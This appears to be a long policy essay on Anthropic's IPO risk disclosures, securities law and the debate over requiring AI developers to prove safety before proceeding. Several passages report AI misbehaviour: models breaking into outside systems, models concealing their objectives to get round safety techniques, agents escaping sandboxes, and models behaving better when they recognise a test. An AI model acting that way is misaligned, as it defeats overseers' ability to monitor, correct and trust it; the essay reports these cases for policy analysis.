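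According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will spot every capability it ought to restrict. It also told investors that it might discover some capabilities only after releasing a model.

The risk section took up 93 of the 335 pages. Mills counted about 69,800 words in it, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when the company went public as Facebook in 2012. SEC rules call for a concise discussion, and since 2020 they have also required a summary if the section exceeds 15 pages.

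But length is a poor measure of danger. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business problems, such as its reliance on two large customers, its dispute with the Pentagon, and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts, most of which it must pay whether or not it uses the computing power.

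### What a company risks by leaving something out

A website called The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic had been able to talk about extinction with unusually few consequences, and that this would change once the company had to describe the risk in a document signed by its officers and directors. Such a document does carry legal risk, because under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or omitted one that it should have included.

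Buyers generally don't have to prove that they read the document or that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show they took reasonable care.

Someone who lost money because of an executive's interview would normally have to sue under a different rule, Rule 10b-5, and prove that the executive had lied or been reckless. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate that rule. A company can violate Section 11, however, by leaving required information out of its prospectus.

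A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that when an event may never happen, materiality depends on the event's probability and size. A very small chance of losing the whole company can therefore be worth disclosing, so listing extinction as a risk factor doesn't establish any minimum probability. CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), a Reuters report on another company's filing, also notes that a company doesn't necessarily expect the outcomes it lists.

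The SEC's staff check whether a company has disclosed enough. They don't decide whether the shares are a good investment or whether the product is safe, so Anthropic could describe a danger and then sell its shares without showing that it could control that danger.

### The "bespeaks caution" doctrine

Companies have a second reason to warn of many risks. Under a doctrine called "bespeaks caution", a court can dismiss a claim that an optimistic forecast misled investors if the same document contained specific warnings about what could go wrong. The leading example is a dispute over Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. His company sold $675 million in bonds in 1988 and told buyers it believed the casino would earn enough to pay the interest. The casino struggled to pay within months of opening, and the bondholders sued.

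The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in 1993. The prospectus had warned that the casino was unfinished, had no operating history and might not bring in enough cash. The court held that, given those warnings, the company's stated belief could not have misled a reasonable investor.

Anthropic's prospectus has the same structure. The company's founders wrote that they wanted to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, but the risk factors include a statement that "we cannot assure you" Anthropic will achieve its purpose. An investor who later complained that AI had done more harm than good would struggle to show that anyone had promised otherwise.

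The protection has limits:

- It covers forecasts and not statements about the past or present.
- The warning has to fit the particular danger. A general remark that investments can lose money isn't enough.
- A company can't describe something as a possibility if it has already happened. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision and then dismissed the case without ruling on it.

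A company selling shares for the first time has less legal protection for its forecasts than one that is already listed. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the similar protection developed by judges for its prospectus, which gave its lawyers more reason to make the warnings specific.

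### Whether the warning went against Anthropic's interest

Under Section 11, buyers could recover at most what they paid in the offering. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, so the limit is about $81.3 billion. If an extra paragraph reduced the chance of losing that much by one in a million, it would save the company about $81,000 on average, probably more than the lawyers charged to write it.

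A frightening paragraph can also deter buyers. If it lowered the price by one cent a share, Anthropic would raise $9.8 million less. But investors had already read Hubinger's post by October, so repeating a softer version of it probably cost Anthropic little, and leaving it out would have given a disappointed shareholder an obvious complaint.

Anthropic had good reason to include the warning whether or not its leaders believed it, so the warning isn't a statement against interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's lawyers would have included the warning 98% of the time if the company's leaders thought the danger was real, and 90% of the time if they privately thought it was nonsense. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.09, so a legislator who thought the danger 5% likely before reading the prospectus should think it about 5.4% likely afterwards.

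The same reasoning gives other passages more weight, especially those about things that Anthropic had seen happen.

| What Anthropic told investors | Kind of claim | Weight as evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|
| People inside and outside the company worry that AI could threaten humanity | Report of a concern | Low, because it would be true even if the worry were mistaken |
| Capabilities may outrun safety measures | Forecast | Fairly low, because a cautious lawyer would include it anyway |
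| Safeguards are incomplete and people have got round them | Present and past fact | Fairly high |
| Its best models have shown they could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons | Present fact | High, because it invites regulation and the company ran the tests |
| Four models broke into outside systems | Past fact | High, though Anthropic had to disclose it |

Anthropic said it found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. But Nolan reports that it also told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Its reassuring statements therefore need more scrutiny, because finding no problem is weaker evidence of safety if Anthropic is less able to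 detect one.

A developer that relies on judgement calls, incomplete safeguards and measurements that may get worse, as these passages describe, would struggle to show that its next model is safe, which affirmative safety would require. AI that improves itself could make this harder. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a business plan built on such AI, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned this process could pass flaws from one model to the next in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

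A plaintiff could use any of this against Anthropic as the company's own statement, without having to argue about whether the speaker had authority.

### The limits of insurance

Anthropic also told investors that it may not be able to insure itself adequately. It wrote that no single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity (money to pay claims) or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers, like forecasters, have no records of similar events to help them price the risk.

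The statement is hedged, and a lawyer would have reason to include it even if the problem were unlikely. But others can check it by asking insurers how much cover they would sell and at what price.

If Anthropic is right, suing after a catastrophe would leave most victims without compensation. At the end of its first day of trading, the company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.27 trillion. That entire sum would cover about an eighth of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the shares would presumably be worth far less by then. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the rest of the cost would fall on the victims or on governments. This is a problem for critics who accept the risk but prefer lawsuits afterward to proof of safety in advance. It doesn't show that requiring proof is the best alternative, since a government could also set up a compensation fund or require developers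 to hold more capital.

### Other AI companies

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on 20 May and listed in June. The risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to an Associated Press report carried by Mint. In an earlier draft seen by Reuters, SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexual images made with its AI products, "which has occurred in the past". That wording avoids Facebook's mistake of presenting a past event as merely a possibility.

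In the draft, SpaceX's lawyers also toned down what Musk had said in an interview, much as Anthropic's lawyers toned down its employees' fears. Musk said in January that putting AI data centres in space was "a no-brainer" and would be the cheapest option within two or three years. SpaceX told investors that the idea relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to CNA's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*.

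Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in its risk factors. If she is right, SpaceX's warnings were milder even though Musk had put the chance of annihilation at up to 20%, which suggests that an executive's estimate of the risk doesn't determine what his company tells investors.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), OpenAI filed confidentially in June, so the public can't compare its risk factors. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported on OpenAI's plans to list as early as 2027. Companies that are already listed update their risk factors in annual reports. Microsoft has told its shareholders since 2018 that AI algorithms may be flawed, which is a much milder warning than one about extinction.

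### How investors priced the warning

Despite the warning, investors ordered about six times the number of shares on sale, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, while the main American indexes fell by more than 2%.

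Investors had already lowered their estimates of the company's value, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. The Paypers links the lower estimates to a company briefing on its finances and to the market, and doesn't mention extinction.

The share price couldn't measure the risk of extinction in any case. Suppose an investor thinks a share will be worth $100 if humanity survives. A 10% chance that the company goes bankrupt would reduce what she should pay to $90, because money she kept in the bank would hold its value. But if everyone dies, the money in the bank will be worthless too, so only the futures in which people survive should affect her choice between the share and the bank. She should therefore be willing to pay $100 whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Mowshowitz makes the same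 point about Anthropic's bonds, which would perform identically to its shares if AI killed everyone. A frightened investor might decide to spend more of her money now, but that would lower the price of nearly every investment, not just Anthropic's.

Investors do have reason to worry about smaller disasters that they would survive. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow. A break-in at a hospital could bring lawsuits, lost customers and a government order to stop training, and any of these could reduce the share price. But the price would reflect only the harm that Anthropic expected to pay for. It would leave out most of the cost of a large catastrophe if the company couldn't afford that cost and insurers wouldn't cover it.

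## From an admitted risk to a duty to show safety

Anthropic told investors that AI might threaten humanity, and could then sell them shares without showing that it had the danger under control. Advocates of affirmative safety want a different rule for building AI systems. Their third premise is that a risk as large as insiders describe, once lawmakers believe in it, justifies requiring developers to show that their systems are safe before they proceed. This premise is about what governments ought to do, so it would need an argument even if every insider put the risk at 10% and nobody doubted their honesty.

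### Severity, irreversibility and consent

A company that invents a new kind of chair can normally sell it without asking permission. If the chair collapses, the buyer can sue, the company can redesign it, and other manufacturers can learn from the mistake. This works because the harm is limited and people are around afterwards to put things right.

A legislature that assigns the burden of proof is choosing which mistake to risk in doubtful cases, stopping a safe system or allowing a dangerous one. If allowing a dangerous system is L times as bad as stopping a safe one, allowing a system makes sense only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1/(1 + L). That cut-off is 1 in 10 if L is 9 and 1 in 1,000 if L is 999. Suppose, for simplicity, that Hubinger's 10% is the chance that one particular system kills everyone. A regulator who believed that figure and still allowed the system would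 have to think extinction at most nine times as bad as holding back a useful product. That is hard to defend if the regulator could approve the product a year later.

Irreversibility matters because other industries became safe partly by learning from failures. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators put a whole aircraft in a water tank, repeatedly pressurised the cabin until it split, and traced the failure to metal fatigue. Later designs were safer as a result. Nobody could learn from an extinction this way, so evidence of safety has to come first. Delay also does irreversible harm, since some people will die waiting for a cure, but that harm is much smaller.

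The people at risk also haven't agreed to the risk. Stuart Russell has compared the race to superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance of death. Amodei's old estimate of 25% is higher, and Hubinger's minimum of 10% is equivalent to one bullet in ten chambers.

Russell is right about consent, since a man who plays Russian roulette chooses to risk his own life, while AI developers also risk other people's. But AI, unlike Russian roulette, could help cure diseases, and developers may be able to lower the risk by being careful. A patient with a fatal illness might sensibly accept an operation that has a 10% chance of killing her, provided the surgeon asked her first.

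Lack of consent alone doesn't create a duty to show safety, because people impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive. The risk must also be large. A legislature can accept a risk on behalf of the people who elected it, but the US Congress can't accept one on behalf of people in India.

### What other industries tolerate

Some regulators have published numbers for how much risk of a disaster is too much. The table compares four of these numbers with the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's estimate, which is about 1.05% if the risk is spread evenly over the decade.

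| Source of the figure | Harm | Figure | Hubinger's 10% in the same units | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on aircraft design | One type of failure that destroys the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 1.2 in a million per hour | About 1,200 |
| US benchmark for nuclear reactors | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1.05% per year | About 105 |
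| British guidance on industrial risk | An accident that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 per year | 1.05% per year | About 53 |
| US Supreme Court's example in the benzene case | Death of an exposed worker | 1 in 1,000, with no stated period | 10% over ten years | 100 |

The aircraft row treats the world as a single plane that flies for ten years without landing. Engineers derived the one-in-a-billion figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and faulty systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, so the target for all systems together was 1 in 10 million per flight hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The target for the whole aircraft is probably the fairer comparison, and Hubinger's estimate is 12 times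 that.

The nuclear benchmark is less strict than it looks, because it applies to each reactor separately. If the world's 400 or so reactors only just met it, the chance of core damage somewhere would be about 4% a year. People can tolerate this because core damage usually stays inside the building, as it largely did at Three Mile Island in 1979. The British figure is the closest match because it concerns a single event that kills many people, but that event is 160 million times smaller than the one Hubinger had in mind.

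Aircraft and reactor engineers can calculate risks from the failure rates of pumps, valves and engines, but Hubinger's figure is a judgement that nobody can check in that way. The comparison therefore shows only that, if he is anywhere near right, AI developers are running a risk that no regulator of aircraft or reactors would accept.

### The benzene case

The best-known numerical threshold in American law for when a risk is worth regulating comes from a dispute about benzene, a chemical in petrol that can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Researchers had found leukaemia among workers who breathed much higher concentrations, but OSHA had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. It relied on a policy that treated any exposure to a carcinogen as unsafe unless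 someone proved it safe. Without that proof, employers had to reduce exposure as far as feasible. Advocates of requiring proof of safety want governments to treat AI in roughly the same way.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk at the old limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, he wrote, but if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, "a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant".

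Hubinger's 10% is a hundred times the Court's example of 1 in 1,000. A legislator who was 99% sure that the risk is zero and gave Hubinger a 1% chance of being right would put the risk at 1 in 1,000. If she gave him a 5% chance, she would put it at five times that. Even the median superforecaster's 0.38% is nearly four times the Court's example, though it covers the rest of the century.

The same arithmetic would work for anyone who predicted the end of the world with enough confidence, however weak their reasons, so Hubinger's post needs evidence for its 1% or 5%.

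An individual worker's risk also differs in kind from the risk of extinction. Suppose 100,000 workers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from benzene over their working lives. About 100 of them will almost certainly die, but the deaths will be spread over decades, so doctors can count the cases and survivors can campaign for better ventilation. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction most likely kills nobody, and otherwise kills everyone and prevents any future generations. The average is 8 million deaths, but in neither case do survivors learn from deaths and reduce the risk. The workers also earn a wage and can look for another job.

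Most of these differences suggest that the limit for extinction should be stricter than 1 in 1,000. It would be strange to protect one refinery worker from a risk and then impose the same risk on humanity. The quality of the evidence points the other way, since researchers had counted actual leukaemia cases. Advocates can reasonably use the Court's example as an upper limit on tolerable risk, but not as proof that AI exceeds it.

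The decision favours developers on the burden of proof. Stevens relied on the default that whoever proposes a rule has to justify it, and he worried that OSHA's approach would let it impose enormous costs for little benefit. But he was interpreting one statute, and Congress can write another with a different burden. Even under that statute, OSHA didn't need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

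OSHA tried again in 1987. It estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, a risk almost as high as Hubinger's 10%, and it imposed the limit of 1 part per million that the Court had rejected. By OSHA's estimate, workers had been exposed for nine more years to a risk about 95 times the Court's example because the regulator had to prove the danger first. That delay is the strongest practical argument for putting the burden of proof on industry instead.

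The new limit still left a risk of about 10 in 1,000, because OSHA can require only what is feasible. American workplace law therefore has two stages. The government proves once that a hazard is significant, and employers must then reduce it as far as they feasibly can, whether or not the benefits outweigh the costs. A legislature could copy the first stage for AI by making an agency show that frontier systems as a class pose a significant risk, and then require each developer to show that its own system is safe enough. Insiders' warnings would help the agency make that first finding, and nobody would have to treat them as proof about any particular model.

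### Whether another remedy would do

Someone can admit a risk without supporting any particular law to address it, just as a doctor can agree that a patient might have a stroke without agreeing to operate. Amodei has warned of catastrophe for years and has never endorsed a duty to prove safety, and these positions are consistent.

Supporters of a duty to show safety reply that the milder remedies suit smaller or slower dangers. Lawsuits can't compensate the victims of an extinction, and few victims of a smaller catastrophe would receive much. Amodei agrees that liability is not enough and calls for regulation in addition to the existing liability rules, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also now wants more than disclosure. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025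 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. He then writes that "the risks are clearly here" and that binding regulation should follow.

This justifies only a check before the harm. A government could check every model in advance and still allow each one to go ahead unless officials found a danger. To put the burden of proof on developers, advocates also need the arguments about which mistake is worse and who holds the evidence.

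### If someone worse will build it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". A company that believes this can consider AI extremely dangerous and still think that withdrawing would make things worse.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful company stops, there is a 90% chance that a careless one builds it anyway, so the overall risk is 18%. On these numbers, the careful company should carry on, even though it is running a 10% risk of killing everyone.

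Suppose developers who must show safety reduce the risk to 2% before they proceed. A law covering every developer would then cut the risk from 10% to 2%. If the law covers only American companies, a careless foreign developer, whose risk is 20%, might get there while they wait. The law still reduces the risk as long as the chance of that is below about 44%, because 44% of 20% plus 56% of 2% is roughly 10%.

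The objection is therefore strong against asking one company to stop but much weaker against a general rule. Amodei himself argues for a general rule. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

The rest of the objection is about China. Amodei thinks the United States can regulate its own companies and keep its lead if it also blocks exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stops Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, and prevents theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is longer than Amodei believes. He also asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei would, he objects only to a one-sided pause.

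The careful company's reasoning is also weak because every company can think it is the careful one. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If the race leaves the careful company so little time that its own risk rises from 10% to 18%, it has gained nothing by taking part.

### Counting the benefits

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A rule that delayed those cures would lead to deaths, and those deaths would matter as much as deaths in a catastrophe.

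Around 60 million people die each year. If superhuman AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million preventable deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, as Hubinger estimates, that means removing about one twenty-seventh of it. But if the risk is 0.1%, removing all of it would save only 8 million lives on average, and the delay wouldn't be worth it.

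So the weight of the benefits depends heavily on which estimate is right. The calculation also leaves out future generations, so it overstates the case against delay for anyone who cares about them. It omits the comforts and wealth that AI might bring to the living too, which would count against delay. A legislature could also let people keep using existing models, including for medical research, while developers gathered evidence about the next ones.

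A duty to show safety can take benefits into account. The FDA approves chemotherapy drugs that can kill patients, because the cancer is more likely to kill them. Amodei would like the FDA to speed up approval of drugs discovered with AI's help, and he worries more about regulators delaying those drugs than about the drugs themselves. He wants stricter rules for the AI systems. The distinction makes sense, since a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, while an AI catastrophe could also harm people who never used the system.

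### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

Nobody has a recognised method for proving that a superintelligent system would be safe. One objection is that a law requiring such proof would therefore force developers to stop, so it would be more honest to call it a ban.

Much of the effect of requiring proof of safety depends on what counts as proof. Safety engineers use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a system as safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk. Neither definition requires certainty. A developer could satisfy them for a weak model by showing that it can't do anything catastrophic, even when people deliberately try to make it do so. Such a rule would stop only the systems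 whose developers couldn't make a convincing argument.

That argument gets harder as models improve. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. It can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. But customers may run the model millions of times, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. OpenAI has suggested that developers should track how often their models do this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

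Aircraft makers can't rely on testing alone, because a single plane would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, so they argue from the design. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. This holds only if nothing can disable both at once, and an AI system trying to get around its safeguards could do that.

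The objection is therefore largely correct for superintelligence today, since by Hubinger's account even Anthropic has no plan for aligning it. Advocates can accept this and reply that the ban would end once somebody produced evidence of safety, which gives companies a reason to fund safety research that a permanent ban would not.

Other critics think the rule would be too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This complaint and the one about a ban both stem from the lack of good evidence, which would lead a strict regulator to stop development and a lenient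 one to issue worthless certificates. The wording of the duty can't prevent either outcome, so a legislature would have to decide what evidence counts and who judges it.

### Rules about conduct

Amodei's view that the risk depends on what developers do can also be used to argue against requiring proof of safety. If careful work makes the risk small, a government could require that work (secure servers, monitoring, no live internet access during training) without debating whether the resulting model is safe. Inspectors can check whether a server has an internet connection much more easily than whether a model is trustworthy.

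Rules like these are worth having, but a regulator can rely on them alone only if it knows which precautions are enough. Amodei himself points out that regulators often lack the information they need and legislation written too early tends to miss the real risks. A duty to show safety leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who knows more, and requires it to explain why those precautions are enough. Building codes similarly let an architect depart from the standard design if she can show that hers is as strong.

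Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely without arguing for it. Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under that test, Anthropic continues until it believes AI can't be built safely, whereas affirmative safety would require it to convince someone else of the safety before continuing.

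### Amodei's proposals

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration to regulate the models. He wrote that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model doesn't meet high safety standards. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, his proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

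The detailed proposal is weaker than the comparison with the FAA suggests. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under Amodei's wording, the government could block a model after finding, with the help of these tests, that its risks were unacceptable. Someone therefore has to establish that the model is dangerous, and the company can release it if the tests are inconclusive. The FAA instead requires a manufacturer to show that a new design meets its requirements, so inconclusive tests would prevent approval. The June proposal also applies only to deployment, so it would not cover a model that escaped during training.

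Amodei addressed that gap in November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles. Two are the outside evaluators, who would have roughly the same access as employees, and the wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The other three would cover training and internal use as well as release:

- Developers would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it, and would make serious incidents public.
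- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- The authorities could block models that reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The last principle comes closest to affirmative safety, because a model could fail by not meeting a standard, without anyone having to prove that it would cause a disaster. Amodei doesn't say what the standards would be. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes no values for the capability thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency. He also doesn't make clear who would have to show that a model met the standard. He says only that the government should be able to block a model, through "a well-defined administrative process"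 that prevents arbitrary decisions. Such a process reasonably protects companies from political favouritism, but officials who have to justify each block carry at least part of the burden of proof.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short, and says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Anthropic has started with an even shorter wait of 14 days. But it has also said that it will delay training its next model beyond January if its security and alignment haven't improved enough by then. This resembles a duty to show safety, but Anthropic itself decides whether the improvement is enough.

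Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI doubts that Anthropic will support strong legislation when it matters. He says its lobbyists have backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. That draft would have put a heavier burden on the government than the proposals in either of Amodei's essays. Bullock suggests writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

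### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI has come closer to the language of affirmative safety. In September 2026 it wrote that companies should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Under this standard, companies would not proceed by default. But OpenAI also said that such self-improvement isn't happening yet, so the commitment does not yet require it to give anything up.

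Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI also asked Congress that month for compulsory rules, including alignment evaluations that developers would have to complete before deploying a model. OpenAI's clearest concession came on 28 September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour that makes AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

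The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company. The judges are OpenAI's own senior managers, each of whom should be able to veto a run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The single veto is strict and puts the burden on the team that wants to train the model, but all of these people work for a company that loses ground to its rivals whenever it stops training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the reviews to every stage from training to public release, and the company's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may check the results.

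On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his principles, Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, and said companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass one. Taken literally, this is affirmative safety, in which the developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate and, by default, waits until it has done so.

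| Proposal | What it covers | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duty to show safety | Training, internal use and release | A regulator | The developer waits |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Deployment | The government, after outside tests | The developer can release the model |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, internal use and release | The government or a qualified agency | Unclear |
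| OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | Reinforcement learning | The company's own managers | Any reviewing manager can stop the run |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Each new capability limit | Not specified | The developer waits, if anyone enforces the limit |

OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Until outsiders can verify a company's scores, only the company itself would know when its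 duty to show safety had begun.

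## Developers who reject the warnings

Altman and Amodei have proposed limits that would apply to their own companies. A law requiring proof of safety would also bind companies whose leaders think the danger is distant or imaginary, and the argument's fourth premise is that the law should bind them. Those leaders can object that a rival's fear is no reason to regulate them. The three best-known dissenters dispute different parts of the warnings, and only one of them, Mark Zuckerberg, runs a company that trains frontier models as its main AI business.

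### LeCun on the wrong technology

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, denies that today's methods lead to a dangerous superintelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs a start-up called AMI Labs. In a lecture in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that large language models are very limited and "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Language models mostly learn to predict the next word. LeCun thinks a truly intelligent machine would need an internal model of the physical world so that it could foresee the results of its actions.

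According to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), LeCun also argued in Seoul on 12 October that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

LeCun also told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents. In his view, the agents did what people had asked them to do and escaped because the sandboxes (isolated test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable".

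This explanation of the break-ins is plausible, but it doesn't excuse a developer from showing that its systems are safe. A company that can't build a secure sandbox is dangerous whether its agents are scheming or just following instructions. If the incidents were easy to prevent, showing in advance that they won't recur should also be easy.

LeCun conceded in Seoul that mathematics and software development are exceptions to his claim that today's AI only reproduces what people already know. Software development is the skill an AI system needs to break into computers or write its own successor. He also said that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, provided there are proper safety standards. Jet makers have to satisfy a regulator before anyone flies, but LeCun didn't say who should set the standards for AI or when a company should have to meet them.

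LeCun also does not rule out human-level AI. He hopes that AMI's own systems might go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). In 2024, he said there was no point worrying about superintelligence until someone had at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He and Hubinger therefore disagree largely about which technology will reach human-level intelligence and when.

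### Zuckerberg on the slowdown

Zuckerberg's position has changed. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he said "more hysterical", according to The Obsolete Newsletter. By April 2024 he was saying only that nothing the field would build in the following year came close to posing an existential risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, he took worries about bioweapons seriously but lay awake worrying more about an untrustworthy government or company having very powerful AI.

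In September 2026, Zuckerberg rejected Amodei's call for companies to slow down together. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he told NBC News, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He said each company should take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem, and that there is "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right".

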